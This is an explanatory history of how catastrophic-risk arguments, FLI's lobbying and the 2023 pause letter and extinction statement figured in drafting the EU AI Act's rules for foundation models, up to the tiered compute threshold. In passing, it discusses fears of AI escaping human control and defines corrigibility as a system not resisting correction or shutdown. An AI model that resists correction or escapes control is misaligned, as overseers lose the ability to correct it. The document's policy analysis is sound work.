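# Catastrophic-risk arguments in the making of the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

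## How the EU treated general-purpose AI before the warnings of 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. One part covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The Commission's proposal had no such part. Governments and members of the European Parliament worked it out in negotiations through 2022 and 2023. During those negotiations, prominent researchers and company leaders began to warn in public that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, starting with an open letter in March 2023 that called for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

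The warnings of 2023 rested on a catastrophic-risk argument, meaning an argument for acting on AI because it might cause mass death, irreversible loss of human control or extinction, even if the probability is low or unknown. Participants and critics still disagree about how much such arguments changed the law. Any assessment of their influence has to start before 2023, because EU lawmakers had by then been arguing about general-purpose AI for more than a year, mostly over other concerns.

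### Who writes an EU law

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes legislation. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the national governments, then amend it and must agree on one text. In the Parliament, members called rapporteurs steer each bill. The AI Act had two, one of them the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache. In the Council, the government holding the presidency steers the bill, and the presidency rotates every six months. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021, followed by France, Czechia, Sweden and Spain. Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators settle the final wording with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

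The presidency matters because it drafts the compromise text. Slovenia's first draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), opens by describing this process. National officials discussed the proposal at eight meetings between July and November. In October the presidency asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied. The presidency then wrote the draft from the replies and the discussions.

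The articles of an EU law create duties. The numbered recitals before them explain the articles and guide their interpretation, but are not binding. The Slovenian draft accordingly uses "shall" when it makes a point about general-purpose AI in an article and "should" when it makes the same point in a recital. A court may use the recital to interpret the article, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring a recital alone. A warning that appears only in the recitals therefore changes little beyond how the law is explained.

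### A proposal about uses

The Commission wrote the AI Act largely as product-safety law. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that its main legal basis was the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market. The duties it imposed depended on how a system was used. The Commission wanted to prohibit a few uses, put heavy requirements on "high-risk" ones and require transparency in some others, for example by telling people they are talking to a machine. Other uses would carry no specific duties. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the negotiations, the Commission estimated that high-risk uses would make up no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications, a figure meant to answer the charge of overregulation.

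The scheme depends on a system's "intended purpose", which the draft law defined as the use its provider intends, as set out in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the company or body that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A tool for spotting skin cancer in photographs has one purpose whose dangers can be assessed, but a language model that drafts letters, answers medical questions and writes code does not. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared regulating such systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The Commission had mostly narrow models in mind. It expected a company building a high-risk product to get the information it needed from its suppliers, and asked the developers of pre-trained models only to "cooperate, as appropriate".

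In August 2021, within four months of the proposal, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) pointed out the gap in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. If a company fine-tuned a general language model for legal or medical decisions, the proposal left it unclear whether that company or the model's original developer had to meet the requirements, and they feared a loophole. They also objected to the rule for extending the high-risk list, which let the Commission add a use only if it fell within one of eight listed areas and posed at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already there. Several signatories worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but their examples were modest, such as a digital assistant giving bad financial advice or fake content reducing trust in science.

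### Three presidencies, three answers

On 29 November 2021, the Slovenian presidency proposed a new Article 52a, under which placing a general-purpose AI system on the market would not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who then used the system for a purpose the Act covered, or integrated it into a product with such a purpose, would count as the provider and take on the provider's duties. The presidency also added to the definition of intended purpose that general-purpose systems "shall not be considered as having an intended purpose". The draft defined "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose, so on a literal reading, no use of a general-purpose system could count as foreseeable misuse for which its developer was responsible.

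The French presidency reversed course in the spring of 2022. It drafted a separate title for general-purpose AI and applied some of the high-risk requirements to systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, either directly or as components. Czechia kept that structure, and on 6 December 2022 ministers adopted it as the Council's position for the trilogue. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, describes the Czech text as extending all the high-risk obligations to general-purpose AI, while *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes it as extending only some. Either way, the Council left the content of the duties to an implementing act, a set of rules that the Commission would adopt after the law had passed. A developer could avoid the duties altogether by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms of use.

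Sources differ on why the Council postponed the details. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) links the delay to intense lobbying by large technology companies, which wanted responsibility to rest with the "downstream" firms that deploy their models. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the sequence of events it describes does not prove that lobbying caused the delay. However, TIME did report, from an earlier study by the same group, the industry's argument that general-purpose systems are "purpose neutral" and become dangerous only when somebody applies them to a high-risk task. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives a simpler explanation, that the governments' views were diverging and an implementing act let them avoid a dispute.

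OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers' decision. It had an estimated 100 million users by January, and it made the Council's text look dated almost at once. But governments had already been drafting rules on general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT's release, so neither ChatGPT nor the later open letters can explain why they first took up the subject.

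### The Future of Life Institute in Brussels

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), one of the groups that lobbied on the AI Act, is a non-profit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark founded in 2014 to fight risks that could destroy humanity, with money from Elon Musk and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, among others. According to the Armenian news site NEWS.am, retelling a 2022 Politico profile, FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 with a team that grew to three, and went on to influence some of the most disputed parts of the Act, with Google and Microsoft on the losing side. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, described FLI's staff as pragmatic and competent in law and technology, if sometimes too worried. Others feared that its focus on unlikely threats would draw attention away from pressing ones.

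FLI was open about its motives. In January 2022 its two EU staff members, Brakel and Uuk, took questions on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In *AMA*, they said a first priority in Europe was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". They had chosen to work on the AI Act because no major regulator had yet legislated on AI, and the first such law could influence what other regulators did. Asked how they differed from the academics and officials around them, they answered that many in the EU gave little thought to the long-term implications of AI, but that the gap was small in practice because people worried about bias today also had reason to worry about general-purpose systems.

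Their demands grew more specific over time. FLI's first position paper, of August 2021, asked for a risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, on the ground that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", OpenAI's language model of 2020; the reading notes *Brakel2021FLIPosition* quote the passage. By March 2022 the institute had full legal text ready. Under the new Article 4a that it proposed in the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), providers of general-purpose systems would have to

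- meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its other high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible";
- assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, and look regularly for new risks after release;
- give users and others in the supply chain information about safety, and register the system in an EU database.

A further article would have required an outside body to check that a system complied before it went on sale, which is far more than the Council adopted.

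The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) public reasons for covering general-purpose AI differed from its stated priority. Its May 2022 paper *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* cited harms that had already happened: extremist text, anti-Muslim bias, leaks of personal data, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that told a person to commit suicide. FLI also argued that a flaw in one model could spread to hundreds of products, and that small European firms would carry the legal burden for systems that American companies had built and only those companies could properly test. Neither this paper nor the March one mentioned extinction in its case for covering general-purpose AI. The closest FLI came was a passage on monitoring in the March paper. Researchers had found that GPT-3, past a certain size, could do calculations as well as produce text, and FLI expected larger systems to show other unexpected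 and "potentially risky" abilities.

These arguments brought FLI allies who did not share its main priority. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) describes a parliamentary hearing on 21 March 2022 at which Tegmark asked that general-purpose systems meet the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Catelijne Muller of ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, compared such systems to chemicals, for which a manufacturer is liable even though it may not know how they will be used. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it sensible to test a system once, at its source, instead of at every small firm that integrates it. Tudorache wanted as few exclusions as possible.

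Two months later the French text required builders of general-purpose AI to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to run a risk management system. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced it under the heading "France backs major FLI position". The text closely matched Tegmark's request, and FLI had just held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants, but this is weak evidence of influence. Voss had proposed a version of the same idea in a draft opinion before FLI published its recommendations, the Cambridge researchers had raised the problem the previous summer, and ALLAI was independently making the case about small firms. The safest reading is that FLI was an early and unusually well-prepared member of a coalition whose shared arguments concerned liability and present harm.

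### Expected value, precaution and what a provider can foresee

When catastrophic risk did come into the open, its advocates drew on two forms of argument that work differently and fail differently.

One argument uses expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the size of the loss. If the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 8 million lives. A rule that lowered that chance by a tenth would save an expected 800,000 lives, about as many as die on the EU's roads in forty years. On these numbers, a legislator should accept considerable cost for a small reduction in an improbable risk. But there are no past extinctions by AI from which to estimate the probability, and if the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the same rule would save an expected 80 lives. Counting future generations makes the loss so large that almost any probability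 above zero would justify the rule. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, while others take it as a sign that the method fails. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) raises a more practical objection. It grants that long-term risks deserve thought, but argues that talk of superintelligence crowds out the governance that highly capable models already need.

The precautionary principle allows authorities to act without proof or an estimate of probability when the possible harm is grave and the science is unsettled. It is firmly established in EU law. The treaties name it as a basis of environmental policy, and the EU's courts have extended it to public health. In 1998, ruling on the ban on British beef during the BSE crisis, the Court of Justice held that the institutions need not wait until the reality and seriousness of a risk are fully apparent. But the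 principle has limits. In its guidance of 2000, the Commission called for measures that are proportionate and open to review as knowledge improves. In the Pfizer case of 2002, about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's lower court held that a purely hypothetical risk could not justify a restriction. A precautionary case for AI rules would therefore depend on whether human extinction by AI is an uncertain risk or a purely hypothetical one. The Cambridge submission of 2021 used a mild form of precautionary reasoning. Its signatories argued that the Commission should have the power to add new risk areas later because nobody could anticipate the effects of general-purpose technology.

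Product-safety law applies a narrower test. Under the 2021 proposal, a provider had to account for misuse that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". A company selling a chatbot can foresee that people will ask it about their symptoms whatever the instructions say, so it must plan for that even if the harm in each case is small. A larger possible loss does not make the test easier to meet. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people equals 8 million expected deaths, and might justify precaution if there were enough scientific evidence for it, but it may not count under the foreseeability test if nobody can describe the conduct that would cause it.

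FLI had based its case on the foreseeability test, but its own example of GPT-3's arithmetic did not fit the test well, because an ability that surprises a model's developers is hard to call foreseeable. The institute conceded in its papers that providers could not foresee every use, and its draft Article 4a addressed this by requiring them to keep looking for new risks after release. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" appeared again in December 2023, in the definition of systemic risk.

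## The open letters of 2023 and the Parliament's rules for foundation models

In the spring of 2023, fears about advanced AI reached a much wider public. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), researchers and entrepreneurs called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is dated 22 March. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable model, earlier that month. The press took up the letter on 29 March, when Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed. By 5 May, 27,565 had signed.

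FLI's lobbying papers had focused on liability and present harm. In the letter, it added a catastrophic-risk argument. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and automate even fulfilling jobs. They also asked whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". They did not use the word "extinction", and they left the probability of such an outcome and the path to it to the books and papers in their footnotes.

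"Pause Giant AI Experiments" argued for a strict form of precaution. It said developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence needs stronger justification the larger the possible effects. It also said systems should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Product-safety law, which uses a test of foreseeability, requires much less.

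The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the leading developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new AI regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. It did not refer to the AI Act. Two days after the letter made the news, FLI said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking a halt to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

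The best-known signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A few researchers at Google's DeepMind also signed. The heads of the companies that a pause would have affected most were not on FLI's list of prominent names.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders had not signed. The center's director,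 Dan Hendrycks, argued that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19 and that it was not too early to set up institutions for AI. But the statement did not propose any law, agency or pause, so a chief executive could sign it without accepting any particular rule.

### Twelve MEPs answer the pause letter

On 17 April 2023, between the two warnings, twelve Members of the European Parliament who were writing its version of the AI Act replied to the first warning in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. The signatories were Tudorache and his co-rapporteur, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei; eight shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill on behalf of their political groups; and two members who had steered the opinions of other committees. The twelve came from five of the Parliament's seven groups, from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives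 and Reformists.

The MEPs wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, the public's wide access to it and a year of rapid improvement in models that generate complex content had led them to pause and reflect on their work. They then took note of FLI's letter, saying they shared "some of the concerns" in it but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They did not specify which concerns or statements they meant, so it is unclear whether they considered the question about nonhuman minds a fair concern or alarmism.

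The MEPs also said they agreed with the letter's "core message", which they described as a need for "significant political attention". That was a generous reading, since the signatories had demanded that companies stop training larger models and that governments force them to if necessary. The MEPs endorsed neither step. They treated the letter as a call for legislation when they already had a bill before them.

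Their one promise about their own work was to use the AI Act to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models". By a foundation model they meant one that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The aim was to steer the development of very powerful AI in a direction that is "human-centric, safe, and trustworthy". Everything else was a request to somebody else:

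- They asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI.
- They asked democracies to consider systems of oversight, and other countries to show restraint.
- They asked companies to be more open with regulators and to "maintain control over the evolution" of the AI they were building.

The MEPs came closest to expressing the fear of losing control in their request to companies and in their warning that inaction could widen the gap between AI's development and "our ability to steer it". They took the idea seriously enough to include it, but in an appeal to companies rather than among the rules they promised to write.

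The MEPs were also hearing from people who wanted tougher rules for other reasons. That April, researchers including Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute published a policy brief against exempting the original developers of general-purpose AI. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 institutions and individuals backed it. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) reported that the MEPs' letter followed a call by prominent AI experts for a wider Act, which was probably this brief. FLI's letter had cited a paper by Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models, but she had publicly criticised the letter for focusing on hypothetical future risks. An MEP could support rules for foundation models for her reasons without accepting the case for a pause.

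### Article 28b, duty by duty

The promised rules became Article 28b of the position that the Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023. The European Parliament (2024) later printed the full text in the EU's Official Journal. The article applied whether a provider sold its foundation model as a standalone product, built it into something else, offered it as an online service or released it under an open-source licence. It had no threshold of size or capability, since tiers entered the negotiations only later. Before putting a foundation model on the market, a provider would have to

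- identify, reduce and mitigate "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document any risks it could not mitigate;
- use only datasets that it had examined for suitable sources and possible bias;
- achieve "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life;
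- follow standards for saving energy and resources, once such standards existed, and make the model's consumption measurable;
- write technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building on the model, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years;
- run a quality management system, with some freedom to experiment in how it did so;
- register the model in an EU database.

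The first duty protects a list of interests broad enough to include a catastrophe, since a model that helped somebody kill thousands of people would endanger health and safety. But the duty covers only foreseeable risks, a restriction the Parliament carried over from product-safety law. It would apply to misuse a provider could foresee, though probably not to the disasters whose course is uncertain, which were the subject of much of the pause letter.

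The provider also had to document "remaining non-mitigable risks after development". If a company found a serious danger it could not remove, Article 28b required it to record the danger but did not forbid release or require an authority's permission. Under the pause letter's proposal, a developer could not have released a system until it had shown the system to be safe.

The Parliament mentioned independent experts in both the duty on risks and the duty on technical qualities, each time as an example of an appropriate method. In recital 60h it explained that it had not required them because expertise in assessing these models was lacking and methods for third-party audits were "still under development". The industry was developing its own methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Parliament accepted such internal assessments if they were extensive,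 and suggested that companies involve independent evaluators.

Three of the technical qualities are unusual in a product law. Predictability is how well developers can anticipate what a model will do, and interpretability is how well people can understand why it does it. Corrigibility is a term from AI safety research. A corrigible system does not resist when its developers try to correct it or shut it down. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on extinction risk, popularised the term in a 2015 paper. Its use is the strongest hint in the article that somebody involved in the drafting knew that literature. But neither the article nor its recitals define it, and a lawyer could just as easily take it to mean that a provider must be able to fix errors.

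Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, had three further duties. They had to meet the Act's transparency rules, for example by telling people that they were dealing with a machine. They had to train their models with adequate safeguards against content that breaks EU law, without infringing freedom of expression. And they had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

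### Traces of the catastrophic-risk argument

Neither Article 28b nor the four recitals that explain it, 60e to 60h, mention extinction, weapons or the loss of human control over AI. The drafters wrote about control mostly in a commercial sense. In recital 60g, they justified the new duties by arguing that a company building on somebody else's model lacks control over how that model is developed, and that the "consequent power imbalance" makes it unfair to leave the company with the whole burden of compliance. FLI, ALLAI and others had been making this argument since 2022.

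In recital 60h, the Parliament came closer to the safety researchers' meaning by calling on providers to develop "sufficient technical understanding and control over the model". But the same sentence asks them to manage only "reasonably foreseeable risks", and the recital then names illegal content, copyright and "potential misuse" as the questions that generative AI raises. In recital 6a, which covers AI systems of every kind, the Parliament wrote that the law addressed new risks from "delegating control to AI systems", especially systems that can evolve after deployment. The drafters then discussed how opaque systems make it hard to hold anyone accountable, but they did not discuss disasters.

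These recitals are more about uncertainty than catastrophe. The Parliament pointed to "significant uncertainty" about how foundation models would evolve, and to their "unexpected impact". It left narrower models out of the article because they are easier to interpret, which makes their behaviour "less unpredictable". Someone worried about either extinction or biased hiring tools could support all of this. The text alone therefore cannot show which worry moved the drafters, though the order of events narrows the possibilities.

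### What the dates rule out

| Date in 2023 | In the Parliament | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | The rapporteurs circulate duties for general-purpose AI | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Tudorache promises rules for "foundational models" | Date on the pause letter |
| 29 March | | The pause letter makes the news |
| 17 April | Twelve MEPs publish their call to action | |
| 27 April | The political groups agree on a text | |
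| 11 May | Two committees approve it by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions | |
| 30 May | | The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement |
| 14 June | The full Parliament approves it by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions | |

The pause letter cannot have given the Parliament the idea of regulating these models. The rapporteurs presented a set of duties for them on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter and fifteen days before the letter made the news. Meyer (2023) reported this the next day in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*, citing the news site Euractiv. The law firm Akin and Raiffeisen Bank International's *AI Act and ChatGPT* also give 14 March as the date. On 9 March, Wallace (2023) had already reported in *AI Act's definition of 'high risk' is final obstacle to a deal* that one of the two lead negotiators promised to cover systems such as ChatGPT.

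FLI's earlier lobbying may still have influenced the March draft, but the credit would then belong to its arguments about liability and foreseeable misuse. The draft also differed from the Council's approach in a way that the letter did not cause. *Highlights from the Past Week*, the newsletter of the German internet industry association eco, noted that the rapporteurs had listed the duties in the law itself, whereas the governments had left them for the Commission to decide later.

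Much of Article 28b was in place by then. According to Meyer's summary, the March draft would have required providers to document the risks they could not mitigate, find and reduce bias in their training data, and undergo external audits of performance, predictability, safety and interpretability. The draft defined general-purpose AI as a system "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The committee text of 11 May, quoted by the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2023), defines a foundation model in almost the same words. Meyer does not mention corrigibility, but a short newspaper summary could easily have left it out.

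The Parliament's text seems to have become weaker on external checks after the pause letter. The March draft provided for audits by outsiders, while Article 28b named independent experts only as an example. The Parliament thus moved away from one of the signatories' more practical demands, which was for protocols that outside experts would rigorously audit.

The Center for AI Safety's statement came too late to shape the wording. The groups had reached their deal on 27 April, and a parliamentary official told Euractiv (*MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*) that all of them would have to support it without tabling alternatives. The conservative European People's Party kept some freedom to contest the limits on biometric surveillance, but not the rules for foundation models. There is also little sign that the statement won extra votes in June. Support was about 82% of those taking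 part, including abstentions, in the 11 May committee vote, based on the result reported by Wodecki (2023) in *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*, and about 80% in the June plenary.

The pause letter could have affected the Parliament's rules in the four weeks from 29 March to 27 April, when MEPs separated foundation models from other general-purpose AI and gave them stricter rules. On 13 April, Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported that the law would cover general-purpose AI but that it was still unclear how. A week later, Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) described a revised text with the new distinction. The call to action came between the two reports and promised such rules. But AFP's *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence* (2023) shows that Tudorache had told a reporter before the letter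 was in the news that the Parliament would propose rules for general-purpose AI, "and foundational models in particular". Given these dates, the letter could at most have added urgency to an existing plan and made it easier for other groups to back.

### ChatGPT and copyright

Reporters who followed the negotiations usually gave a different cause. In early March, Volpicelli (2023) reported in *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* that the chatbot had made lawmakers rethink their plan. To show why ChatGPT needed rules, two German MEPs had given speeches in the Parliament that it had drafted. When MEPs postponed a committee vote planned for 26 April, Euractiv and Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributed the delay to ChatGPT and similar systems.

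Tudorache's change of mind fits this explanation. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a Reuters report by Coulter and Mukherjee, draws on interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. In February, Tudorache had told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth, and that he was "more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator". By 14 March, before FLI had published anything about a pause, he was proposing detailed duties.

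The Parliament's papers had touched on the subject before then. Inside Privacy summarised earlier drafts that applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, and IAPP's *EU Parliament considers compromise amendments to AI Act* mentions a proposal to treat AI-written text as high-risk if readers could mistake it for a person's.

In an article for Tech Policy Press, a writer from FLI also gives ChatGPT much of the credit. The writer recalls that the institute and others had warned of the gap in August 2021, and argues that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". This is useful evidence because FLI had every reason to credit its own open letter instead. However, MLex's *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* points out that ChatGPT did not start the debate.

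ChatGPT's popularity explains the timing of the rules better than their content. A popular chatbot gives lawmakers an obvious reason to require labels and worry about misinformation, but it does not by itself lead them to corrigibility. That idea most likely came from people who worried about losing control of AI. Their influence is also hard to separate from ChatGPT's, because the pause letter was itself a reaction to OpenAI's models.

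According to four people who attended the meetings, Tudorache and Benifei proposed on 17 April, the day of the call to action, that companies disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Getty Images was then suing the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and OpenAI faced criticism for keeping its data secret. Axel Voss wanted companies to ask rights holders for permission first, but his colleagues rejected this as too restrictive. The disclosure rule won support across the parties, and the MEPs settled the details within eleven days. In its account of the final deal, Euractiv named one other significant late change, a duty to design generative models in line with EU law and freedom of expression. These two are the best-documented additions from the weeks after the pause letter, and neither concerns catastrophic risk.

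### Objections from developers and industry

Resistance began the day after the deal, when LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, announced its protest in *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* (2023). In the letter, *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION argued that open models are safer because outsiders can inspect them, and that they spare small European firms from depending on a handful of large companies. It feared that rules treating every foundation model as high-risk would entrench those companies. It asked for rules that open-source developers could reasonably meet, requirements proportionate to actual risk, and public supercomputers for research.

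LAION's dispute with the pause letter was mostly limited to what happens after a model is released. Open publication lets more people find a model's flaws, but a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The inability to recall a model matters more the worse one expects its flaws to be. LAION did accept that the highest-risk systems should be tested under strong security once scientists broadly agreed which systems those were, and Hector Geffner, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen University, signed both letters.

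The Parliament partly accommodated LAION's position. Recital 60g states that the new duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems". The Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, also lists exemptions for research and for AI components under open-source licences. But Article 28b expressly covered open-source foundation models, including small ones. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had signed the call to action, defended the result as "innovation-friendly", pointing out that others had wanted to ban ChatGPT or classify it as high-risk.

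Open-source groups kept lobbying lawmakers. In EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a coalition that included GitHub, Hugging Face and LAION asked them to tailor Article 28b to different ways of developing and using models. By September, LAION's *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) was calling for regulation to focus on applications rather than open models, a position close to the Commission's 2021 approach.

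At the end of June, some 160 people, most of them business leaders, objected to the cost of the Parliament's rules in an open letter to the European Commission, the Council and the Parliament. The signatories included the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom, the founders of the French start-up Mistral AI, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. They argued that the rules would regulate foundation models heavily "regardless of their use cases" and would drive innovative companies abroad and investors away. They wanted the law to state broad principles and a specialist EU body to work out the details as risks emerged.

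"We know very little about the real risks", the business leaders wrote, and so Europe should not fix detailed rules in law. The signatories of the pause letter had seen the same ignorance as a reason to stop. The business leaders did agree that developers owed a duty of care, that companies should label AI-generated content and that new models needed safety tests before release. Article 28b already contained versions of these requirements, so the main remaining disagreement was about rigidity and cost. In a paper for the trilogues that summer, the Future of Life Institute (2023) took the other side. It praised the Parliament for placing most responsibility on the builders of general-purpose AI, and cited aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 under heavy regulation while traffic grew.

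Microsoft asked lawmakers to replace "reasonably foreseeable" risks with "identified" ones, but the original phrase stayed in the law. The change would have given companies more certainty, since they would have answered only for dangers already on a list. It would also have rewarded companies for looking less hard, because they could not be blamed for failing to reduce risks they never identified. Catastrophic risks offer few past cases to learn from, so the duty to search for them matters more than the duty to deal with those already known.

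### The extinction warning in von der Leyen's speech

In her annual State of the Union speech to the Parliament on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in full and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts. The head of the EU's executive had now raised the risk of extinction, which the Parliament had not mentioned in Article 28b or its recitals, with the legislators negotiating the AI Act.

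She used the warning to argue for speed and international cooperation. She called the Act a blueprint for the world and urged the Parliament and the governments to adopt it as soon as possible. She also proposed a global panel of AI experts like the UN's climate panel, voluntary commitments from companies until the law took effect, and access to Europe's supercomputers for AI start-ups. She did not ask for any new duties on foundation models.

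## The Spanish presidency's tiers and the training-compute threshold

The Parliament's Article 28b put the same duties on every foundation model. In October 2023, negotiators began to replace it with a tiered approach that put light duties on all such models and heavier ones on the most capable. They eventually used training compute to decide which models were capable enough for the heavier duties, and set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of these operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications, that a developer uses to train a model.

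Negotiators had reasons for wanting tiers that were unrelated to catastrophic risk. But the training-compute threshold resembles one proposed by researchers who feared that advanced models could help people build weapons or could escape human control.

### From uniform duties to tiers

The Commission seems to have proposed tiers before the Spanish presidency did. At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October, it orally proposed two, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), which relays a report by the news service Contexte. Developers of all foundation models would follow best practices such as documentation, verification of sources and testing. For some models, the Commission would consider further duties, such as evaluation or red-teaming by third parties.

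Open Future, which campaigns for open access to knowledge, noted that this resembled its July proposal with EleutherAI's open-source coalition to protect small and open developers. Unnamed people close to the talks said in Gulf News' *It's a similar tiered approach* that negotiators had a similar motive, wanting to address concerns about models like GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups.

The same report compared the plan to the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms. Under that law, all platforms have basic duties, and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have heavier ones. Negotiators could copy this tiered structure without taking a view on extinction risk. It was also a compromise between the Council's focus on high-risk uses and the Parliament's rules for every foundation model.

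On 17 October, the presidency circulated a paper on possible compromises, including one on foundation models, Euractiv reported. The plan then under discussion had three categories:

- **All foundation models.** Hub France IA (2024), a French industry association, lists the planned duties as documenting the model, its training and the results of internal red-teaming, and carrying out model evaluations.
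- **"Very capable" foundation models.** Their developers would have extra duties. Training compute was one proposed way of identifying these models.
- **"General purpose AI systems at scale".** This category was for widely used systems, and the number of users was a possible test.

At the trilogue of 24 October, negotiators agreed on how to classify high-risk applications and worked out general guidance for "enhanced" foundation models, according to IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023). They did not reach a final deal, and they left most of the discussion of banned uses and policing for 6 December. Taylor Wessing (2023) reported that an agreement on tiers now seemed likely, with the Parliament giving up its demand for uniform rules.

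### The draft for "high-impact" models

In early November, the presidency put the plan into legal language and called the models in the upper tier "high-impact". Under its proposal, the Commission alone would enforce certain duties on foundation models. It could open an investigation on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to a model. According to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), the Commission would have to use adversarial evaluation (red-teaming) for high-impact models. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that the Commission could delegate audits to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers, and that the plan included a scientific panel.

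The presidency's tiers were stricter than Article 28b for the most capable models, since Article 28b made outside experts optional, but weaker for all other models. AlgorithmWatch complained that the presidency was leaning towards the Council's position, because most models would have only basic transparency duties.

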